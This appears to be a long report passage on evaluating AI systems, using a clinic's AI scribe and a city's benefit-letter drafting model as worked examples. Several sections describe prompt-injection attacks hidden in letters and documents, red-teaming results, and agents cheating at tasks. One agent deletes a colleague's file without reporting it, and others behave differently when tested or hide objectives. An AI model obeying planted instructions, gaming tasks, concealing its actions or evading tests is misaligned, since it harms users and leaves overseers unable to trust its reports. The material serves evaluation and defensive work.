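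The evidence on how carefully people fill in AI checklists is more direct. Researchers who submit papers to EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, have to answer 23 questions about their work. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the answers for 3,214 papers accepted in 2025. They found that 53% of authors in the main part of the conference dismissed the potential risks of their work. Authors who answered "no" to a question were supposed to explain why, but 44.9% of these explanations were empty or at most ten words long.

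Some of those short answers were probably adequate, since a paper on an obscure point of grammar may pose no risk worth discussing. Word count is also a crude measure of thought, and the study didn't examine whether anyone was harmed. But the people answering knew their answers would be public and still often gave little or no explanation. A supplier filling in a private questionnaire for a customer has even less reason to answer carefully.

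### When a checklist is worth having

The strongest argument for checklists is that they take little time and few resources to introduce, and they help people notice what is missing. The eight hospitals each introduced theirs within a month, and only two of the safety measures on the list required significant resources. A clinic with no engineers to run an attack on its AI scribe can still ask who will be responsible for a wrong note, and may discover that nobody has thought about it. In one study in the review by Deng and colleagues, practitioners said a set of Google guidelines had helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked.

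Checklists can also do harm if they replace something better. A manager with a completed form may see no need to pay for a test, and staff who have to fill in five forms have less time to read the scribe's notes. This is hard to avoid when the organisation also shows the form to regulators, because answering "no" honestly then causes it more trouble than answering "yes" without checking.

The successful surgical programme had several features often missing from AI checklists. A surgical team uses its list for every patient, while there is still time to give a missed antibiotic, whereas a buyer may fill in an AI checklist once, months before the first error. Many of the surgical items are actions that a colleague can see, and some have a known link to harm. For example, earlier research had found that giving antibiotics at the right time reduced infections. Each hospital also had a local leader,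 trained its staff, adapted the list to its own routines and counted complications. The study team said in a Harvard School of Public Health announcement that checklists must be short, extremely simple and carefully tested in the real world.

Another medical programme had similar success against catheter infections. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* contrasts Ontario with Peter Pronovost's programme, which cut these infections from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. Pronovost's team, too, counted the infections it was trying to prevent.

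The clinic could write a list like this for its scribe. Before approving a note, the doctor would answer four questions from memory: which allergies and medicines the patient mentioned, what worried the patient most, what the doctor advised, and what should happen next. The doctor would then look for each answer in the note. This would take perhaps half a minute and, unlike a box labelled "I have reviewed this note", is meant to help the doctor find omissions, which reviewers find hardest to catch.

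To test the list, the clinic could use it in alternate weeks and compare how many planted errors the doctors catch with and without it. The doctors would probably remember some of the questions in the weeks without it, so the comparison would understate the benefit. Haynes and colleagues compared the same operating rooms before and after the surgical checklist was introduced because they had a similar worry about assigning it to some rooms and not others.

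## What does technical safety evaluation measure, and how far can it be trusted?

Technical safety evaluation measures how a system behaves, how it fails and how well it resists attack, under conditions that the testers state. For the clinic to learn how many mistakes its AI scribe makes, someone has to test the scribe itself, because planting errors in notes only measures how many mistakes the doctors catch.

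### Testing a scribe from start to finish

Suppose the clinic and its supplier evaluate the scribe together, including the agent that reads referral letters and books appointments. They begin by listing hazards. A note might omit an allergy, list ten times the right dose or end up in another patient's record. An instruction planted in a letter might make the agent send a file to a stranger.

They then decide how often they could accept each of these. They might tolerate one omitted allergy in 10,000 notes, but an awkward sentence in every second note. They should agree on the limits before seeing any results, because a team that has already paid for the software will be tempted to choose limits that the results meet.

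The test cases should come from the clinic's own work. Actors reading scripts in a quiet room won't reproduce a patient who mumbles or a toddler who screams while the doctor discusses medicines. With the patients' permission, the clinic could use recordings of real appointments and have a doctor write down what each note has to contain. It would also need extra recordings for rare hazards, since most patients never mention an allergy.

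The testers run each recording several times because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can include a detail in one run and omit it in the next. This randomness also helps attackers who can try repeatedly. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on agents built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. A single try succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 tries at each task, the average rose to 80%. Success rates differed widely between tasks, and a stolen file matters far more than a harmless email, so the clinic should report a separate result for each hazard.

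Next, the testers attack the system with letters that contain hidden instructions, and revise the letters based on how the agent reacts. They also test the scribe with the doctors who will use it, because their habits affect how many errors reach the record. The Swedish mammography trial tested software and radiologists together for the same reason. Every week after release, the clinic compares a random sample of notes with the recordings, and it repeats the main tests when the supplier changes the model.

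### Tests and documents in two published procedures

AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, covers most of these steps. It has 11 principles, including safety, security, robustness and fairness. Each principle is divided into items that give a desired outcome, a process for reaching it and the evidence to keep. A company using the framework answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item and elaborates where needed.

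| Step | Example for the scribe | Closest match in AI Verify | Form of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hazards | Omitted allergies, stolen files | Assessment of how likely and how severe the harms are | Document |
| Set acceptance limits | One omitted allergy in 10,000 notes | Decision by the system's owner and others on whether scores are acceptable | Judgement, with no fixed limit |
| Build test cases | Recordings of real appointments | Benchmarks and prompts that fit the use | Technical test |
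| Run them repeatedly | Ten notes from each recording | Check that the same input gives consistent outputs | Document about a test |
| Attack the system | Letters with hidden instructions | Red-teaming | Technical test |
| Test with users | Doctors reviewing notes with planted errors | Evaluation in real-world scenarios | Document about a test |
| Monitor after release | Weekly sample of notes | Review by someone who knows the use | Document |

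Only one of the 17 safety items is a technical test. For it, the company prepares prompts that might provoke harmful answers, runs them along with a red-teaming exercise, and has people such as the product manager and the risk team decide whether the scores are good enough. For the other 16, the company provides documents, such as a procedure manual or a risk assessment. None of the 14 security items is a technical test, although for one the company provides records showing that it tested the system's security before release.

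A company could therefore complete most of AI Verify without measuring anything. The documents still matter, because a test result is hard to use if nobody recorded which version of the model produced it. Under one item that would suit the clinic particularly well, companies that rely on someone else's model should build their own test set and check the vendor's accuracy claims.

The Fraunhofer catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the developer first works out how much protection the application needs, then analyses the risks, sets criteria, and describes measures for the data, the AI component, the software around it and its daily operation. An assessor judges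 each risk area, then the dimension as a whole, and finally the trade-offs across all six.

The risk analysis and the assessor's conclusions are written arguments. Between these two steps, tests provide evidence about, for example, how reliable the application is in ordinary cases and how well it handles disturbed inputs. The catalogue can't set one pass mark for every application because the criteria depend on how the application is used.

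### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose the testers compare 300 notes with their recordings and find no omitted allergy. The scribe may still omit some. If its true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians look for the *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

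(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is the rule that Tan cites. With 300 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

The table applies the bound to 5,000 doctors who together write 100,000 notes a day. It assumes that comparing one note with its recording takes 15 minutes.

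| Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 | 7.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 75 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 7,500 |

The bound is the highest rate that fits the result, not an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. But a clinic that wants to show that no more than one note in 10,000 omits an allergy would need about 30,000 notes without an omission, or roughly four years of full-time work. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so one omission in 300 notes is compatible with a rate as high as 1.6%.

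The real bound can be higher than the one the formula gives, for several reasons. A scribe can omit an allergy only if the patient mentions one. If patients mentioned allergies in only 30 of the 300 appointments, the scribe could still be omitting up to a tenth of the allergies patients mention. If the person who compares the notes with the recordings notices only half of the omissions, the bound doubles. 300 notes from one doctor with a clear voice and a good microphone are also much weaker evidence than 300 notes from 30 doctors, because one doctor's cases resemble one another.

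### Attackers choose their cases

The bound also assumes that future cases will come from the same mix as the test cases. An attacker breaks this assumption by searching for the rare case that causes a failure. Suppose one wording in a million makes the booking agent send out a patient's file. A test with 3,000 randomly worded letters would almost certainly miss it, and the clinic would conclude that the risk was below 0.1%. An attacker who found the wording could use it in every letter.

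CAISI's tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that an agent can seem more secure than it is when tested only against existing attacks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that the team hadn't used to develop it.

Red-teaming competitions let many people search for such attacks at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one that the security company Gray Swan ran with help from CAISI, the UK institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models in 41 scenarios, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and left no sign of it in its final answer to the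 user. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then received a normal-looking list of emails.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against each model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including the clumsy ones, and don't measure an attacker's chance of ever getting through. At 0.5%, participants needed about 200 attempts per success, which is not many for someone who can send letters automatically. Successes also kept rising in step with attempts, so the participants don't seem to have been running out of ideas.

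Dziemian and colleagues found attack templates that transferred to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models. NIST adds that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. More capable models weren't reliably more secure.

In some ways, the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could read the conversation before they wrote the planted text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message, not as a forecast of how often attacks will happen. The models tested are also old now, and repeating the competition is probably the only way to keep such figures current. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has done so several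 times, most recently in August 2026.

Another approach is to estimate what an attack would cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal method that would work against either for less than an estimated $14,000. A cost is easier than a failure rate to compare with a threat. For example, $14,000 would deter a bored teenager, but probably not a gang expecting to sell 100,000 medical records.

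### How often agents cheat

An agent can also do harm without an attacker, by cheating at its task. If the clinic tells its agent to clear the backlog of referral letters, the agent might mark them all as processed without reading them. Researchers call this reward hacking. It often begins in training, where a model rewarded for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the work.

In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing measurements of this and other behaviour. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

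iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The clinic could build its agent on either model, host it in the same building, tell patients about it in the same words and have the same receptionist approve its work, so none of the five criteria would reveal the difference.

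Even the lowest rate is not negligible. If the clinic's agent had 100 opportunities a day to cheat and an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each one, it would cheat at least once on about 55% of days. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan makes the same point and recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero.

A good result on one hazard is weak evidence about another. In the tracker's test of resistance to hidden instructions, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the best result. Another Google model, however, had the worst result for cheating. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result for resisting hidden instructions, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, also an open-weight model.

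The rates also depend on how the testers define cheating and how tempting they make it. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating probability of 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, while Gray Swan's figure for the same model is 4.1%. Grok's rate is 78% on CheatBench, and Grok 4.7's is 50.9% in Gray Swan's test. Grok did worse than Claude in both tests, but neither test measured how often an agent would cheat with the clinic's referral letters.

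The UK AI Security Institute checked for cheating when it tested AI models' hacking skills. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 over 475 runs each, and says that most models did not acknowledge it afterwards. An AI monitor reviewed the records of the runs, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

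Gray Swan has commercial ties to the industry it measures. It does private evaluations for AI developers, and it worked with Nvidia on 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full control over the findings. Nvidia's last place is some evidence for that. Gray Swan also keeps the test questions private so that developers can't inflate their scores by training on them, but this makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

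### Why results may not carry over

The tracker and the competition mostly tested models, while the clinic would use an application. The supplier adds instructions, tools and settings, and any of them can change the result. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports on attacks against 15 models, some made in a single message and others over a longer conversation. For eight of the models, the success rates of the two types differed by more than 15 percentage points, and which type succeeded more often varied by model. The longer attacks succeeded about 45 percentage points less often against Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on. A buyer usually can't see such a setting or learn whether the testers used the same one.

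Testing the whole application would solve this problem but make the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less exact as testers move from a model to a system and then to several interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). A test of the clinic's scribe covers the microphones, the template and the doctors, so if the error rate rises, nobody can easily tell which of them caused it.

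The version people use can also differ from the one testers examined. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Tests of the filters could have gone perfectly in those eleven months without revealing the gap, because the fault was in where the filters ran.

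A test may also measure the wrong thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports advice that Anthropic gave developers in November 2026, including an example about suicide. A model that refuses every question on the subject gets an excellent score on a test that counts refusals, but it leaves a person in crisis without help. Anthropic also warns that a model may answer the first message well and the fifth badly, and that results can change with small choices such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. It advises testers who use an AI model to grade answers to compare the model's grades with those of human experts.

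Testers are often short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses models' knowledge of biology, publicly disclosed that it had four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before its release. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR notes that no law requires developers to accept outside evaluation, so they can largely dictate the terms.

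### Models that behave differently under test

Some AI models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models think nobody is watching. This matters a great deal when testing whether a model has hidden aims, but little for most of the scribe's errors, because a model that mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" will do so in a test too.

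Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, distinguish claims that tests can support from claims that they can't. Testers can measure a model's bias, bound its robustness to specified disturbances, or show that it has a certain ability. They can't show in the same way that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one whenever it recognises a test produces the same results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "fragile assurance" for cases where the evidence doesn't support the claim based on it, even if the claim is true.

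Bayes' rule shows how strong this argument is. Let *h* be the probability, before any test, that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and let *q* be the chance that such a model passes the test anyway. If harmless models always pass, the probability after a clean result is

*hq* / (*hq* + 1 − *h*).

Suppose *h* is 2%. If a model with a hidden objective always recognises the test, *q* is 1 and the probability remains 2%, however many tests it passes. If the test exposes the objective half of the time, *q* is 0.5 and one pass lowers the probability to about 1%. Behavioural tests therefore provide some evidence unless the model conceals its objective perfectly. But nobody knows *q* for a new model, and testers can't estimate it from earlier models that passed with hidden objectives, because those models went undetected.

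Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that today's models don't cheat in pursuit of any very long-term goal. Seth and Sankarapu limit their claim to the gravest risks and accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for ordinary ones. They think AI Verify's claims match its evidence better than those of the other frameworks they examined, because many of its claims are narrow enough to test.

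For the most serious risks, they also want evidence from inside the model. This could come from a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in the numbers a model computes. They cite research in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, there would be about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer caught. Outside evaluators also rarely get the access to a model's internals that a probe needs, and Seth and Sankarapu don't think such methods are mature enough to rely on alone.

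### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's assessment of its models shows how these limits affect a decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers its models as of 15 July, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

Anthropic bases this rating on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that they are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without its knowledge, and that its monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm. The report lists ways the argument could fail, such as models noticing tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

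METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published an outside review in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were less impressed by the safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't sure Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

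The reason for a model's low risk rating affects whether the rating will hold for later versions. A model that is safe because its safeguards work may stay safe as it becomes more capable, if the safeguards improve too. If it is safe only because it can't do much damage, each more capable version weakens the argument that it is safe.

The review openly states its limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR also discloses that it gets access to unreleased models and free use of AI companies' products, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It says it takes no other payment from these companies.

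METR has since received much more access. Its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them doesn't show what the better access changed. Six METR researchers now have access similar to an Anthropic employee's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but said six people can't audit a frontier AI company, and compared them with the much larger teams of examiners at big banks.

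### From test results to a safety case

To make a safety case for the scribe, the clinic would combine test results with facts about its own setting. It might claim that the scribe will cause no more than one allergy in 4,000 to go missing from patients' records.

Suppose the supplier has tested 3,000 appointments in which a patient mentioned an allergy, and the scribe omitted none. The upper bound on its failure rate is then about 0.1%. Suppose also that doctors caught 40 of 50 planted omissions, or 80%, in the clinic's own exercise. Multiplying 0.1% by the 20% that doctors miss gives a residual error rate of 0.02%, or one in 5,000, which is within the limit.

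Besides the multiplication, the safety case must give reasons to believe that the supplier's patients resemble the clinic's, that the clinic uses the version the supplier tested, and that planted omissions are about as hard to notice as real ones. Fifty planted errors are also a small sample, so the doctors' true catch rate may be lower than the measured one. If it is only 70%, the residual rate is 0.03%, or about one in 3,300, and the claim fails. The claim also fails if the clinic shortens its appointments and the doctors stop reading carefully, even if the software has not changed.

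The safety case needs a different kind of argument for hijacking, because an attacker chooses the situations the agent faces. If the clinic can show that the agent has no tool for sending files outside the building, it doesn't have to estimate how often hidden instructions would make the agent send one.

Any assumption in a safety case can become outdated. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a change to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

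Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI developers. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say the third and fourth aren't yet feasible. They share the worry, supported by experience with website certificates, that auditors may go easy on clients they depend on for income, and they call for other ways of paying for audits.

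### Who can afford it

A large AI developer can pay for months of testing and a long report. Anthropic's is 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. A family clinic can't afford that, but it could spend an afternoon testing its booking agent with letters that contain hidden instructions, and a week or two comparing 300 notes, though not 30,000, with their recordings.

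Clinics could share the work, since many of them use the same few products. Ontario's programme has 20 approved vendors and more than 5,000 physicians, or about 250 physicians per product if they were spread evenly. If each physician compared 12 of a colleague's notes with the recordings, 3,000 notes would be checked per product. At 15 minutes a note, this would take each physician three hours. The province could then publish each scribe's error rate, broken down by hazard, and ask physicians to repeat the three-hour check when a vendor replaced its model.

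## What do the criteria and the tests each say about the same application?

If Ontario published an error rate for every AI scribe, a clinic might find that the most accurate one was hosted abroad. It would then have to weigh the test result against the hosting criterion.

Suppose a city uses a language model to draft 10,000 letters a month telling applicants how much housing benefit (money that helps tenants pay their rent) they will receive, from what date and why. The model runs on the city's own servers, and the city discloses in every letter that AI helped write it. Each figure in a letter links to its source in the case file, such as a payslip or a tenancy agreement. A caseworker signs each letter before it goes out. The city uses the application only for these letters, so the application meets all five criteria.

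### Testing the letters

The city takes 500 past cases, has experienced staff work out the right answer to each from the file, and compares the model's drafts with their answers. Twenty drafts, or 4%, contain a wrong amount, date or reason. At that rate, 400 of each month's drafts are wrong. The city then plants errors in some drafts, and the caseworkers catch 60% of them. If they catch real errors equally well, the residual error rate is 4% × 40%, or 1.6%, and 160 wrong letters go out every month.

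With a sample of 500, the true share of wrong drafts could plausibly be about 2.6% to 6.1%, which would mean roughly 100 to 240 wrong letters. The catch rate matters just as much, and published figures vary widely. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers followed 58.7% of a chatbot's incorrect answers even when they already knew the answer, so they rejected only about 41%. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a cut of about 88%. The city would send about 235 wrong letters a month at the health workers' rate and about 50 at the note reviewers' rate. Neither task is much like checking a benefit letter, so the city has to measure its own caseworkers' catch rate.

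Applicants and landlords also send in documents, which can contain text that only the software reads. The city's testers hide instructions in documents 50 times, and five of these change the draft. In one, a tenancy agreement shows a rent of €700, but a line in white type gives it as €950. The draft's link takes the caseworker to the right page, where they can see the €700 if they look. In another, the hidden line is an instruction to leave out a second tenant's income, so the draft has no figure for that income for the caseworker to click on.

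Despite this 10% success rate, far fewer than one letter in ten is at risk, because hardly any applicants would try such an attack. But someone who did could try again with another document. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who made seven attempts would be more likely than not to succeed at least once. The estimate of 160 wrong letters excludes any caused by attacks.

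The tests also don't show whether tenants are worse off than before. If caseworkers writing by hand got 3% of letters wrong, the city used to send 300 wrong letters a month, and the application has cut that number almost in half. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit that found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. But when six physicians wrote notes by hand for those six cases, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The city can easily make a similar comparison because it still has the letters it sent in the 500 past cases.

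### A better model that breaks four criteria

Suppose a foreign company offers the city a model that gets 0.2% of drafts wrong. The model runs abroad, and the letters go out without a caseworker's signature. They don't mention AI, and they give the benefit amount without the figures used to calculate it. This version fails the criteria for hosting, disclosure, checkable results and human approval, but it sends 20 wrong letters a month instead of 160.

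| | Local model with caseworkers | Foreign model without caseworkers | Foreign model with caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts a month | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 240 | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong letters a month | 160 | 20 | 8 |
| Who may get access to the data | The city | The city, the provider and foreign courts | The city, the provider and foreign courts |
| What an applicant can contest | Each figure and its source | Only the final amount | Each figure and its source |

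The last column assumes that the letters include the figures again and that caseworkers still catch 60% of errors when only one draft in 500 is wrong. The 60% rate is probably optimistic, since people tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

A manager who looked only at the criteria would choose the local model with caseworkers and send 140 more wrong letters a month than with the foreign model. The manager would learn from the criteria that a caseworker signs every letter, but not that caseworkers miss 40% of the errors or that hidden text can change a draft.

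A manager who looked only at error rates would choose the foreign model and might not notice that a foreign provider now holds thousands of tenants' payslips. The test on past cases couldn't reveal this, because a draft can be equally accurate wherever the server is. It also counted a wrong letter as one error whether or not the applicant could get it corrected. Applicants who can see the figures behind their award will sometimes spot a mistake and appeal. But even if none of the foreign model's wrong letters were corrected, 140 of the 160 people with wrong letters from the other version would have to get them corrected for appeals alone to make up the difference, which seems unlikely.

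Comparing wrong letters with exposed data is harder. Suppose that using the foreign provider adds a 1% chance each year of a theft that exposes the files behind all 120,000 of that year's letters. That averages 1,200 exposed files a year, while the better model prevents 1,680 wrong letters. Even if the city trusted both numbers, it could not determine by testing how many stolen files are as bad as one letter that leaves a tenant short of rent.

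Both methods miss some errors because the case file itself is wrong. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulates ways of checking decisions in SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI can detect wages a caseworker copied wrongly from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. State auditors look for such omissions by interviewing recipients again and collecting new information. The city's test used only the files, so a draft that repeated a mistake in the file would have counted as correct.

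### Working back from ten wrong letters

Suppose the city accepts at most 10 wrong letters a month, or 0.1% of letters. If caseworkers miss 40% of errors, at most 0.1% / 0.4, or 0.25%, of drafts can be wrong. By the 3/*n* rule, the city needs about 1,200 past cases with no wrong drafts to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low. At 15 minutes a case, that is 300 hours of work. If caseworkers caught more errors, the city could accept more errors in the drafts and run a shorter test.

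| Share of errors caseworkers catch | Highest acceptable share of wrong drafts | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 60% | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 600 |
| 90% | 1% | 300 |
| 97.5% | 4% | 75 |

To keep its present model, the city would need caseworkers who catch 390 of every 400 wrong drafts. It would also have to demonstrate this, for example by planting 120 errors and finding that the caseworkers caught them all.

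The zero-failure test often fails good models. A model that gets one draft in 2,000 wrong is five times better than the city needs, yet it would fail about 45% of the time by making at least one mistake in 1,200 cases. A test that used 1,900 cases and allowed one mistake would give the same protection against a bad model, but would fail the good one only about a quarter of the time. The city should choose between these tests before it sees any results.

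The limit of 10 is a choice, and it treats a €2 error like a €400 one. American law measures SNAP errors by amount. A state's payment error rate is the money it overpays or underpays as a percentage of all the benefits it issues, and in the 2024 fiscal year errors of $56 or less didn't count. Chohlas-Wood explains that from October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits. Some could owe more than a billion dollars a year.

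Such a penalty gives states a strong reason to find and correct mistakes, but some have considered restricting eligibility or leaving SNAP to avoid the cost. The city could likewise meet its limit by refusing to process complicated applications, so it should also count how many people it turns away or keeps waiting.

### How the criteria depend on one another

The city can't treat the five criteria as separate layers of protection, because a weakness in one often affects another. Caseworkers can approve letters properly only if they have time to check them. If each check takes 5 minutes, checking 10,000 letters a month takes about 833 hours, and at 10 minutes it takes twice as long. If the city removed the links without hiring more staff, caseworkers would still sign every letter, but they would have to skim.

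Chohlas-Wood gives actual review times from a state where experienced caseworkers looked for errors before benefits were paid. They took less than 5 minutes per case when they checked only income, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. In the simulation, a reviewer who searches one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting the errors there. With a specific discrepancy to look at, the reviewer takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. Under these and other assumptions, reviewing cases by risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining risk scores with AI flags. The cost advantage held across a wide range of assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that AI can flag errors in SNAP cases as well as the simulation assumes.

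Appeals depend on disclosure, and a line about AI isn't enough to support one. In California, counties must send food-benefit applicants a notice explaining the legal basis of the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that this notice is often the only publicly visible justification for how the county applied the rules. The housing-benefit letter serves the same purpose, so it needs entries such as "rent: €700, from your tenancy agreement, page 2", which a tenant can compare with the agreement.

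Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view of significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, which would probably include the foreign model's letters. In its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO tells organisations to explain the outcome in the person's own case instead of repeating a general privacy notice. Someone refused a loan might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and what risk factors the system found. The ICO also recommends analysing the results of challenges, because frequent reversals may reveal a fault in the system. If the system is undisclosed, the city therefore loses complaints that could help it find errors.

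Local hosting can make approval harder if it forces the city to use a weaker model. When caseworkers catch 60% of errors, each extra percentage point of wrong drafts adds 40 wrong letters a month. Open-weight models, which the city could run itself, tend to trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag at three months on its index of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* estimated four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions aren't public. A lag of a few months needn't produce 20 times as many wrong letters, the increase in the invented case. But the larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that the city should test a model on its own cases before trusting a public score.

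Even the relevance of the test results depends on the application's purpose. If the city starts using the same model for letters that demand repayment of benefits, the 1,200 clean cases provide little evidence about those letters, though the servers and caseworkers haven't changed.

### Turning the criteria into requirements

The city can rewrite each criterion so that a test could show that it has not been met. The city also has to add limits on wrong drafts and hidden text, which none of the five criteria covers.

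| Criterion | What the city checked first | Measurable requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The model runs on the city's servers | No applicant's data reaches an unapproved machine | Process marked dummy files and search outgoing traffic for them |
| Disclosure | Letters mention AI | 90% of readers can name the figures behind the award and explain how to appeal | Ask 100 applicants to read sample letters |
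| Checkable results | Figures have links | At least 99% of links lead to the right figure, and checking a letter takes 5 minutes or less | Follow 300 links and time 50 checks |
| Human approval | A caseworker signs | Caseworkers catch at least 60% of errors, including omissions | Plant 100 errors every three months |
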